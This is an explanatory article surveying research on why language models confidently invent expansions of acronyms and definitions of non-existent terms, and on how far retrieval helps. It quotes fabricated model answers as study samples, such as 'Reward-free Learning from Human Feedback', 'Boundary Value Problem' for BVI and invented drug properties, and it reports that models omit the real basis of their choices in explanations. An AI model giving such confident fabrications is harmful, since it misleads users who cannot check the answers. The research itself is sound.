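# Why language models confidently invent acronym expansions and technical terms, and how far retrieval prevents it

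## What the error looks like

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. People often ask these assistants what an abbreviation or technical term means. If the term is rare, used in only one trade, or nonexistent, the assistant may give a fluent, specific meaning that is wrong, with no hint that the term was unfamiliar. Researchers call such answers "hallucinations", a loose word that covers several kinds of failure. The narrower term "fabrication" means a specific claim that neither the model's training nor its input text supports.

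Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sorted hallucinations into six types, one of which they named "acronym ambiguity". In their example, a model given the prompt "RLHF in reinforcement learning" expanded RLHF as "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback". The correct expansion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Rawte and colleagues do not name the model behind the example. The fifteen models they tested range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the example does not show what a current model would do with an acronym that has since become common.

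Only one word of the expansion is wrong, and it begins with the right letter. The prompt contained the correct word. The error reverses the meaning, because the usual form of the method turns human judgments into a reward. Rawte and colleagues count acronym errors among the mild types of hallucination, which may be fair for the news-style passages they studied, but when someone asks only what the letters mean, a wrong expansion makes the whole answer wrong.

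### Four errors that look alike

"Acronym ambiguity" runs together errors with different causes and possibly different cures.

In the RLHF case, the model gave the wrong expansion for an acronym with an established meaning in the field. Models make the same mistake with programmers' abbreviations. *Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT expanded "wt" in a piece of code into "waterTemperature" instead of "waitTime", and "se" into "searchEngine" instead of "ScriptingEnvironment". Wrong expansions often match the letters, as these do, but not always. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had NASA scientists question an assistant about papers the scientists had written. One question concerned BVI (blade vortex interaction) noise, a sound that helicopter rotors make.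 The assistant expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a term from the mathematics of differential equations whose last initial doesn't match. It then discussed monopole terms, although BVI relates to dipole terms, a different kind of sound source.

In other cases the expansion is real but belongs to another setting. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024) describes a report in which "CNP" was a doctor's initials. ChatGPT explained it as "Certified Nurse Practitioner", a real job title, and a dictionary of abbreviations would have supported the wrong reading. Specialised fields are prone to this error because their short forms often match better-known ones. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) describes how a poorly balanced prompt can push a model towards an acronym's dominant expansion. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in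 Harmful Online Communication* (2026), on the language of cybercrime forums, warns of overconfident errors where a community uses an abbreviation in its own way. Models can misread ordinary words in the same way when a contract or manual redefines them. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gives "pool" and "position" as examples of words that a protocol manual may narrow to a precise technical sense.

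Models also invent expansions for names that only look like acronyms. Nike, the sportswear brand, is named after the Greek goddess of victory. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common human misconceptions, includes a question about what the letters in "NIKE" originally stood for. *Truth Forest* (2023) reports that LLaMA 2-Chat answered "Nike, Inc. Kicking Everybody's Butt". The initials spell NIKE with an extra B, and the first word of the expansion is the name itself.

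Some false expansions were invented by people, not by the model. LLaMA 2-Chat also expanded "posh" as "port out, starboard home", a false story that people have repeated in print for decades, so the model could have learned it from existing text.

A model can also define a technical term that does not exist. To study this, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a program to make up thousands of terms. For "entermolecule chemistry", the program spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" together and substituted the result for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". Another made-up term, "levamisole dermatitis", joins a real drug to a real skin condition. Jung and Gonen kept only terms with no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They concede that a term missing from the collection may still be in use, especially if someone coined it after 2023. The method needs no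 answer key, because any information a model gives about a nonexistent term as though it existed is fabricated by definition.

The invented answer can be elaborate. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of models that write code, a large model was asked about a nonexistent "Hirsch-Tanaka" method and credited it to a mixture of real and invented authors.

The right response to a made-up term is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the term is unknown. Jung and Gonen also count as abstention a request for more context, a suggestion that the user has misspelt a similar term, or a guess from the parts of the name, if the answer presents it as a guess. For "levamisole dermatitis", for example, "possibly a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reply, but a confident account of its symptoms and first discovery is not.

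A reference work or a colleague can supply the correct expansion of a real acronym. But "NIKE" has no expansion and "entermolecule chemistry" has no definition, so the only good answers are to say so or to decline to answer.

### How a model produces an expansion

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A frequent word tends to be a single token, while a rare string breaks into several. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

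If x is the prompt and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after "RLHF stands for" a weak model gives "Reinforcement" a probability of 0.55 and "Reward" 0.25, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. One run in four then begins with "Reward", and the model continues from that word. If "-free Learning from Human Feedback" has a probability of 0.3 given that start, the complete wrong phrase appears in 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 of runs, or about one in thirteen. Each probability measures how well a token or phrase continues the text. What the model has learned about RLHF affects the output only through these probabilities, and the basic procedure doesn't check the finished phrase against a dictionary.

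Because the software picks from a distribution, the same question can produce different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from outside terminology. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for a researcher's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known, and returned three different dates, all wrong. Fabrication also occurs without random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token each time. Jung and Gonen ran Google's Gemini models at temperature zero and still got fabricated answers about non-existent terms, so those answers were made up of the models' most probable tokens.

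The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, a computer goes through an enormous body of text (web pages, academic papers, code, books) and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model picks up grammar and style this way, along with whatever information it has about subjects such as railway engineering or dermatology. Pretraining alone produces a program that continues documents, so it may follow a question with three more questions, as many documents do.

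Developers therefore train the model further. They show it examples of good answers and use people's judgments of its own answers to adjust its weights again, for example through RLHF. This training turns a model that continues documents into one that responds helpfully to requests. Developers can also reward or discourage abstention at this stage.

When a model answers without supplied documents, it relies on its weights, which don't change when a user asks a question. The weights are values that make some continuations more probable than others, so an engineer can't open them and correct an acronym as in a table. If a company coined an abbreviation after the training text was collected, or used it only in internal documents outside that text, the weights contain no information about its meaning, but the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token.

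### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching text from a glossary, a document collection or the web and adding it to the model's input along with the question. This changes x in the formula above, and every probability that depends on x, but leaves the weights unchanged. If the input now contains the invented sentence "blade vortex interaction (BVI) is a major source of rotor noise", the model can copy the right expansion from it.

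Supplying the right text can correct an answer that a model gets wrong from memory. In the contract tests of *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a model answered a question wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly once the definition was in its input. For most of the worst errors in *Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations*, the surrounding lines of code or a graph of related identifiers contained the correct full term.

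Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants that search the web before answering often abstain when asked about made-up terms, probably because the search returns no matches. Their observation is informal, and they add that privacy or safety concerns rule out web search in some settings.

The BVI case shows that retrieval does not always prevent the error. The NASA scientists' assistant retrieved sentences from their papers and was told to answer only from those papers, but it still expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem". Retrieval has several stages, from deciding to search to using the results, and a definition can be lost at any of them.

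### Why the error is hard to notice

Readers can check a wrong date or sum against common sense, but a newcomer can check only whether an acronym's expansion matches the letters and sounds like the field, and a wrong one usually does both. "WaterTemperature", for example, sounds like a name a programmer might use. Two fluent English speakers rated Jung and Gonen's generated terms alongside rare real ones, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference in how plausible or specific the terms seemed. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the experience of meeting an unfamiliar specialty, where a made-up term like "pericline circuit" sounds no odder than many real terms.

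The person asking is also unlikely to spot the error, because people look up terms they do not know. Jung and Gonen point out that users rely on models in fields such as medicine and law because they lack the expertise themselves. The explanation that follows a wrong expansion also tends to agree with it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the explanation given after "Boundary Value Problem" as internally consistent, and it might well seem credible to someone outside the field.

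Experts don't reliably notice these errors. In the second phase of the NASA study, ten scientists read the assistant's answers about papers they had written themselves. Without prompting, one of the ten pointed out an invented or wrongly defined term, though there may have been few such errors to find. The results for fabricated citation details are stronger evidence. One scientist noticed these unprompted, because the scientist's own name was wrong. When a checklist asked about them directly, the study's count rose to eight. Someone looking up an acronym for the first time has neither the scientists' knowledge nor the checklist.

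*When Local Definitions Are Missing*, whose tests include the recent GPT-6-astra, finds that models make stable errors on common words with a special local meaning, and that confidence signals do not reliably flag these errors. Repeating the question is a weak check because a stable error comes back when the user asks again.

When asked to write code for a method that does not exist, some models in *Refusing the Impossible* wrote ordinary working code and gave it the fictional method's name. Running this code does not expose the error, and neither does searching software registries for non-existent packages, because only the name is false.

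## How often models get acronyms and technical terms wrong from memory

Published error rates for acronyms and technical terms run from about 1% to about 90%. Both the models and the tests differ, so a rate means little without details of how it was measured. Tests vary in whether the model sees the sentence around an acronym or only the letters, whether researchers count whole answers or matching words, and whether the terms have a right answer at all.

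### Abbreviations in source code

*Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations* tested GPT-4o on 2,253 abbreviations from Java programs, for which human experts had already written down the full terms. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 and is now long out of date.

The prompt gave GPT-4o three worked examples and the name of a variable or method, but none of the surrounding code. The model left 93 abbreviations as they were and expanded the other 2,160. Of those expansions, 781 (36%) were wrong.

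An expansion counted as right only if it matched the experts' answer exactly, so the researchers read the errors to see how serious they were. A minority were other forms of the right word or near synonyms. The other 688 meant something different, and 665 of those had no connection with what the code was doing. Only 39 expansions broke the rule that an abbreviation's letters must appear, in order, in the full term, so a reader who checks the letters would catch about one error in twenty. In one of the 39, the model expanded "dtde" to "dragDropEnd", which has no t.

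The prompt required the model to expand every abbreviation, with no way to mark one as doubtful. But "wt" alone could mean wait time or water temperature, so even a careful programmer given the same instruction would have had to guess.

The researchers then added context. GPT-4o made 361 errors when given the whole file in which each abbreviation occurred, but 231 when given only the three lines before it and the three lines after, even though the file includes those lines. The average file was 4,222 tokens long, and the researchers suspect that the extra length kept the model from picking out the useful part. Adding the whole file corrected 490 expansions that had previously been wrong, but introduced errors in 53 that had been right.

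Even with the nearby code in view, GPT-4o made mistakes that a programmer on the project would not. On a second attempt, with the abbreviation marked, it still expanded "dfc" as "DataFlowControl" instead of "DetectorFactoryCollection". tfExpander, an older kind of program that searches a map of related names in the code and uses no language model, made 174 errors on the same abbreviations. GPT-4o's errors fell to 179 only after the researchers added the second attempt and a filter that removed expansions whose letters did not match the abbreviation.

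### Acronyms in medical text

Hospitals often cannot send patients' notes to another company's servers, so *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a single Apple computer, with 2 to 10 billion weights. Each model read one sentence and had to write the acronym's expansion itself. The sentences came from abstracts of published papers, and real patient notes are probably messier.

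The general-purpose models spotted the acronym in 89% to 99% of the sentences. Expanding it was harder. The best of them, Mistral 7B, scored 0.655, while models with extra medical training scored about 0.81 in a second test. These scores measure how many words overlap with the correct expansion, so they don't mean that 66% and 81% of the expansions were correct. For example, the wrong expansion from the previous section, "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback", would score about 0.8 because it contains four of the five words in the correct phrase.

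Depending on the general-purpose model, between 29% and 44% of the 2,026 expansions (591 to 886) scored 0.3 or less, which means they had little in common with the right answer.

Medical training helped, since the medically trained models clearly beat the general ones on the second test. But the increase from 0.655 to 0.81 is a poor measure of how much it helped, because the second test used more sentences and specified which acronym to expand, while in the first the model had to find the acronym itself.

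Aithal and colleagues ran every question five times. On a companion set of 1,000 non-medical sentences, the models also tended to be right all five times or wrong all five times. They gave some wrong expansions with a stated confidence of 98%. In one exception, MedGemma, one of the medically trained models, was given "SP" in a sentence about hospital staff who check heart devices and replied that the meaning was hard to determine without more context. That is a reasonable reply to a single sentence, although the task called for an expansion.

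### Why choosing from a list hides fabrication

The medical sentences come from GLADIS, a public collection of acronyms in general, scientific and biomedical text. Researchers mostly use it for a different task, acronym disambiguation, in which the model chooses the right phrase from a list of known candidates. The lists average 200 candidates per acronym.

In *LELA*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) built a two-stage system for tasks of this kind. One model scores every candidate against the text and keeps the best ten. A second model reasons about those ten and picks one, repeating this step ten times, and the system takes the majority choice. With Magistral Small, an open model from 2025, the system chose correctly for 78.9% of acronyms in general text, 61.0% in biomedical text and 46.9% in scientific text. The scientific score was still the best in the comparison for that kind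 of text.

Scientific acronyms are harder partly because the most popular expansion is often wrong. A rule that favours each acronym's most popular expansion scores 54.0% on biomedical text, not far behind the full system, but only 12.3% on scientific text. The first stage also kept the correct phrase among the final ten only 63.2% of the time on scientific text. When it did, the second model picked the correct phrase in 74.1% of cases.

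None of these scores measures how often a model would invent an expansion. The model answers with a number from a list of phrases that people really use, so any mistake is a real expansion in the wrong place. A model that would write "Boundary Value Problem" for BVI might still pick "blade vortex interaction" from a list, because those words fit a text about helicopters. The list can also make the task harder, since 200 similar phrases offer many ways to go wrong. And because the GLADIS lists contain the right answer, a model never gains by abstaining.

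In another test, unrelated to acronyms, Haffoudhi and colleagues did let models answer "none of the candidates". The models had to match phrases from job advertisements to a European catalogue of occupational skills, which had no match for 813 of the 1,824 phrases. Magistral Small correctly chose "none" for only 5% to 7% of those 813, depending on how the system had gathered the candidates, and Qwen3-30B did so for 28% to 39%. The prompt asked for the most appropriate candidate, which may have discouraged "none". Still, picking an entry when nothing fits resembles defining a term that does not exist.

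### Made-up terms

PhantomBench, the test that supplied "entermolecule chemistry", contains 62,411 made-up names. Jung and Gonen divide them into 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places. More than three quarters of the terms were derived from one dataset of the full forms of medical abbreviations, so many look like acronym expansions.

For each made-up term, the program replaced half the words in a real one, either with spliced words like "entermolecule" or with whole words from other real terms. For events, it joined a common pattern to a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". The exact-match search covered every name in four styles of capitalisation.

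The models answered four kinds of question about each name: whether it exists, what it means, when it originated and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that were not abstentions. To check Gemini's judgments, Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 answers. Gemini agreed with the group at least as well as any one of the four did.

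The scoring is lenient in that it counts answers as abstentions when they decline to give a date but treat the term as real. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader, was also one of the 21 models in the study, so it graded its own answers.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights went through the whole collection. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about whether the name exists and 33.4% on questions about what it means. The average conceals very different models. Over all the questions, Gemma 3 12B had a rate of 73.3% and Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 7.3%. (The number before the B gives a model's weights in billions.)

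The other models answered questions about smaller samples. For a sample of 1,060 made-up terms, Jung and Gonen give these hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
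| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never accepted a made-up term when asked whether it existed, but when asked what the same terms meant, it answered as though they were real more than a third of the time. People who look up a term usually assume it is real, so they naturally ask what it means rather than whether it exists. Questions about a term's etymology, uses or relation to other terms also led to more fabrication than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because the former allow a wider range of plausible answers.

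Gemini 2.5 Pro shows little gap between the first two questions. With made-up events, works and places, it wrongly accepted 29.3% when asked whether they exist, about the same as its 28.6% on questions about meaning. Qwen 3 8B's results show that a high rate is not inevitable. The two Gemini models, the only closed commercial ones in the study, date from 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of assistants.

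### Impossible programming requests

*Refusing the Impossible*, from September 2026, tested newer models on 270 programming requests written to be impossible to satisfy. Some require something that mathematics rules out, and others name an algorithm, protocol or software package that does not exist. All seventeen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and five came out in 2026.

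The models wrote code based on something false in 54% of cases, refused in 31%, and responded soundly in the remaining 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelt name. The best model hallucinated on 23% of the requests and the worst on 90%. All 17 models wrote code for the "Hirsch-Tanaka" method.

These figures follow a stricter rule than PhantomBench's, because a model that warned the user about the problem but wrote the code anyway still counted as hallucinating. Such hedged answers made up 19% of the hallucinations, while 66% were confident fabrications with no warning. In another 13%, the model solved a different problem without saying so. This split is approximate because the judge, also a language model, agreed with human labels on 94% of the overall outcomes but only 67% of these finer categories.

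Requests worded as routine work, such as a code example for a company's internal documentation, led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 44% for casual questions. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, although the order of the rates stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the type of request. This fits the PhantomBench result, where models also fabricated more when the wording took the thing for granted.

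The study included no closed models, so its rates may not hold for the leading commercial assistants of 2026.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models did not consistently make fewer errors in Jung and Gonen's study. On questions about meaning, the Qwen 3 family's error rate fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion weights to 8.0% at 14 billion, but rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama 3's error rate nearly doubled, from 26.4% for the 8-billion version to 50.9% for the 70-billion version.

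In the programming study, the hallucination rate on requests that were impossible in theory fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest, but on requests that named something plausible but non-existent, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The smaller models ran in a compressed form, which may have made them look worse than they are. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, offer a cleaner comparison, and the larger did no better than the smaller on non-existent names (80% against 79%). This is probably because textbooks explain famous impossibility results, but nobody records that a particular name has never been used.

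The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is mixed. In the table above, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 do well at rejecting a made-up term when asked whether it exists, but poorly on the other questions. They differ from the other models in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. When GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its error rate on questions about meaning fell from 54.8% to 41.0%. But longer reasoning sometimes made it reach its output limit before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, so the improvement may partly come from excluding the unfinished ones.

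*Refusing the Impossible* also reports mixed results for reasoning models. The best model it tested, MiniMax-M3, is a reasoning model, but it reached its output limit before answering on 28 of 361 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 32B, another reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size.

Specialist training is no more dependable. Averaged over the four basic questions, MedGemma 4B's rate on made-up medical terms was 47.2%, well below the 90.1% of the general model it builds on. BioMistral 7B did worse than its general counterpart, at 76.0% against 66.8%. On legal terms, SaulLM 7B also did worse than the general model, at 89.7% against 63.8%. Yet BioMistral was one of the models that beat the general ones on real acronyms in Aithal and colleagues' test, so a model can evidently learn more real medical vocabulary without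 getting better at recognising fake terms.

### Rare terms, and what an abstention is worth

Jung and Gonen argue that made-up terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" are useful for testing models, even though few people will ever ask about them, because models treat them much like rare real terms. They compared how often eight models abstained on made-up names and on real names that occur at most 15 times in their collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the two abstention rates had a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between the rates for made-up names and common names (those that occur at least 500 times) was 0.322.

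This supports using made-up terms to study how models handle rare ones, but the hallucination rate is not the error rate on rare real terms. A real term has a correct definition, which a model that answers may give. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35.0% hallucination rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would be wrong about a rare real disease.

A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Three of the models that abstained most on made-up names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their good result may be general reluctance to answer. *Refusing the Impossible* found almost no sign of this reluctance in programming. It paired many of its impossible requests with similar solvable ones, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to the solvable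 requests. The models that fabricated least on the impossible requests also tended to fabricate least on the solvable ones.

Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them closely and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts, as when a model suggests a similar term the user could have meant. When they checked these claims against web sources, 11 of the 23 answers contained something false or non-existent, but the hallucination rate counts those 11 as successes.

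## How a plausible meaning is built from the form of a name

A model can write a plausible expansion for an acronym that wasn't in its training data, because each letter limits the choice of the next word and the topic limits that choice further.

### Letters and topic

Suppose someone asks about a three-letter acronym in a text on helicopters, and 50 words suited to the subject begin with each of its letters. The acronym then has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 candidate expansions. All of them match the letters and sound like aviation, but engineers use at most a few, or none if the acronym does not exist.

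The model writes an expansion word by word instead of searching through the candidates, and each word makes some later words more probable. After "blade", for example, "vortex" is a more likely V-word than "visa". The finished phrase sounds like a real term because its words often occur together in real text. People also build technical terms from words that belong together, so the real expansions tend to be among the more probable candidates. The model therefore finds the correct expansion far more often than chance would. If engineers used three of the 125,000 candidates, a random draw would pick one of them about once in 42,000 tries.

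*Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) tests phrases that users abbreviate in dialogue, not technical terms. Adding context to the prompt roughly doubled how often Gemini 3 Pro recovered the intended phrase, to 73%. The scoring was generous, since any of five suggestions could count and a language model judged whether the meaning matched.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

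A model has less direct access to letters than a reader does. As *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains, developers assign tokens to letter sequences that appear often, whether or not these form a word or syllable. The model receives a code number for each token, which does not show how the token is spelled. Many people blame this for a well-known failure described in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), in which even the largest models counted only two Rs in "strawberry".

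Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens for a model, often merge an acronym's letters. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, ran all 17,576 possible three-letter strings through GPT-2's tokenizer, and only 2,740 (16%) were split into three single letters. The same acronym can also be split in more than one way. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "HIV", which may become "H" and "IV". In its tests, models that were supposed to replace an acronym with other words often wrote the same acronym again in different tokens, as though this were new text.

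Models learn a good deal about spelling from their training text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) cites research showing that a model's internal representation of a token reliably encodes its letters, especially in larger models. Models may learn this because related words can have no tokens in common. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so a model that has learned how its tokens are spelled can connect the two words. However, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) finds that a model's initial representation of a token lacks full information about its letters, especially those after the first, and that later layers have to supply the rest.

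*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, correctly named the first letter of about 224 of 241 words, but the last letter of only about 28. The larger LLaMA-13B named the last letter correctly for about 188.

For acronyms, this suggests that a model can usually tell that "blade" begins with B but may have more trouble with an acronym's second and third letters if the tokenizer has merged them. That could explain why "Boundary Value Problem", the wrong expansion of BVI from the NASA study, has only its last initial wrong. A simpler explanation is that "boundary value problem" is an established phrase, so once the model has written "Boundary Value", "Problem" is highly probable whatever the third letter is. None of these spelling studies tested acronym expansion, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Only about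 one in twenty of GPT-4o's wrong expansions of code abbreviations broke the letter rule, so letters hidden by the tokenizer probably account for few errors.

### How GPT-2 forms an acronym

García-Carrasco and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, performs the reverse task of reading a phrase and writing its acronym. Given "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", it should continue with "WVZ". They made up 800 such phrases, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They used only words and acronyms whose capital letters remain separate tokens. On average, GPT-2 made the right letter about nine times as probable as the most probable wrong letter.

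GPT-2 processes text in twelve successive layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find the heads that matter. They ran the model on a phrase and on an altered copy, for example with "Tandem" in place of "Lender", then inserted one head's output from the altered run into the original run. If the correct letter was no longer the most likely, that head contributed to the answer.

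GPT-2 predicts the letters of an acronym mainly with eight of its 144 attention heads. The four most important, called letter mover heads, attend to the capital letter of the next word in the phrase and make the model more likely to write that letter. They find the word using the acronym letter just written or, for the first letter, information about word positions. When the researchers replaced the output of each of the other 136 heads with its average value, GPT-2 still predicted acronyms as well as before.

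Expanding an acronym is harder than forming one, because the model has only the initials and must supply the rest of every word. When GPT-2 writes "WVZ", the letters are already in the input and the heads only have to copy them. The experiment shows that a model can link words to initials without knowing what the phrase means, but it does not show how a model chooses the words of an expansion. The experiment was also done on GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards.

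No published study seems to have traced acronym expansion in the same way, but later work measures how often models get it right. In *ACE-ICD* (2025), model size made little difference to how many clinical acronyms were spotted. The smallest model found 84.5% and the largest 90.5%. But the accuracy of the expansions rose from 18.8% with a model of 1 billion parameters to 60.8% with one of 70 billion. The larger model may have memorised more acronyms, or it may be better at working out an expansion from the letters and the surrounding text.

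When a model correctly expands a real acronym, it is hard to tell whether it inferred the meaning from context or memorized it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compares models' accuracy on clinical abbreviations with how often each meaning occurs in a large body of text. "PAC" meaning "post anesthesia care" occurred an estimated 25 times, yet a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model expanded it correctly 60% of the time and a 65-billion-parameter one 89%. Either explanation could account for these results, because the models may have memorized the meaning from even that few examples.

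### Drug names with real endings

Drug names make it easier to separate memory from inference because parts of them are designed to carry meaning. The World Health Organization standardises many of these parts, called affixes, to show a drug's class. For example, the ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would treat an invented drug as real if its name contained such an affix.

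Mo and colleagues started from a list of affixes kept by the American Medical Association and used three names for each affix. The first was a real drug, such as ampicillin. The second attached the real affix to an invented stem, as in "dimicillin". The third, "dimiglimto", used the same stem with an invented ending. Since the last two share a stem, any difference in how a model treats them should come from the affix. The researchers searched Google for the invented names and found none listed as a medication.

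In a multiple-choice test, ten models chose among the definition the affix implies, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In a second test, they answered ordinary questions, such as whether dimicillin is effective for a given condition. The condition came from the real drug, so the question contained a hint, but so did the version with "dimiglimto".

In both tests, models accepted names like "dimicillin" more readily than names like "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice test, the affix influenced the larger models more than the small ones. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, often treated even the meaningless names as medicines. Models also accepted names made by adding an affix to the end of an everyday word, such as "tablecillin", and they invented properties when asked only "What is …?". Asking the models to reason first made them more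 cautious about invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

Mo and colleagues contradict themselves about how consistent the effect is. For the same two models, they report in the main text that few affixes work reliably across different invented stems, but in an appendix that many do.

#### Measuring what a model takes from the affix

The invented names show that an affix can be enough. Mo and colleagues also wanted to know how far models depend on affixes for real drugs. For each of 653 drugs, they compared four versions of the name. Let R be the probability that a model gives to the expected answer for the real name, A the probability when only the affix is real, S when only the stem is real, and N when neither is. The expected answer is the correct definition in the multiple-choice test and "Yes" in the open question. Three scores then divide up the difference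 between the real name and nonsense:

Affix score = (A − N) / (R − N)

Stem score = (S − N) / (R − N)

Holistic score = (R − A − S + N) / (R − N)

The holistic score measures what the model gains only when the right stem and affix occur together, as would happen if it had learned about that particular drug. The three scores add up to 1. With made-up values of R = 0.90, A = 0.70, S = 0.18 and N = 0.10, the affix score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, the stem score is 0.10 and the holistic score is 0.15, so the model would get most of its answer from the affix.

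Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten invented variants of each name and sorted the drugs by the highest score. If a model did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense, they recorded no signal. The results for two open models with 7 billion weights were:

| Main source of the answer | OLMo 3, multiple choice | OLMo 3, open question | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Qwen 2.5, open question |
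|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| Affix | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| No reliable signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

In the multiple-choice test, among the drugs for which each model had any reliable signal, the affix was the main source of that signal for about half with Qwen and 45% with OLMo. The whole name mattered more in the open questions, probably because knowing a drug's class is not enough to tell whether it treats a particular condition.

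OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug occurs in it. Drugs that occur more often had higher holistic scores in both tests. They also had lower affix scores in the multiple-choice test, with a correlation of −0.21, but the open questions showed no reliable correlation with affix scores. These correlations are weak and come from one small model, but they fit the idea that a model relies on the form of a name when its training text contained little about the drug itself. How the tokenizer divided a name had no detectable effect on its affix score.

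#### Real facts about the wrong drug

Two annotators checked 70 model answers that treated an invented drug as real. In 22 answers, they could trace every claim to a real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones, and 15 contained nothing traceable. The paper reports that 78.56% of the answers contained facts about real drugs. Models often presented the invented name as another name for an existing medicine and gave it that medicine's properties.

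The same confusion occurs with real drugs. When asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo described targets, trials and evidence that belong to other drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". Someone who looks up one of these claims may find that it is true of a different drug.

Models seldom mention the affix when they explain such answers. Mo and colleagues asked three models to choose definitions for 70 real drugs for which the affix was the main source, and to explain each choice. The models chose the definition implied by the affix 172 times but mentioned the affix in only seven of those explanations. With invented drugs, where the affix was the only clue, they chose that definition 109 times and mentioned the affix 22 times. The models omitted the affix less consistently for invented drugs than for real ones, and OLMo accounted for more than half of the 22 mentions.

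An explanation that mentioned the drug name's ending would give the reader a useful warning. "The ending suggests a penicillin, but I don't know this drug" would count as an abstention under Jung and Gonen's rules for made-up terms. Models rarely hedge this way. Only 1.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that accepted an invented drug expressed any uncertainty.

#### Where the affix takes effect

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where the affix has its effect. They ran OLMo on a name with a real affix and on a fully invented name, then copied the internal activity at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the definition implied by the affix became more probable, that layer and position carried information about the affix's meaning.

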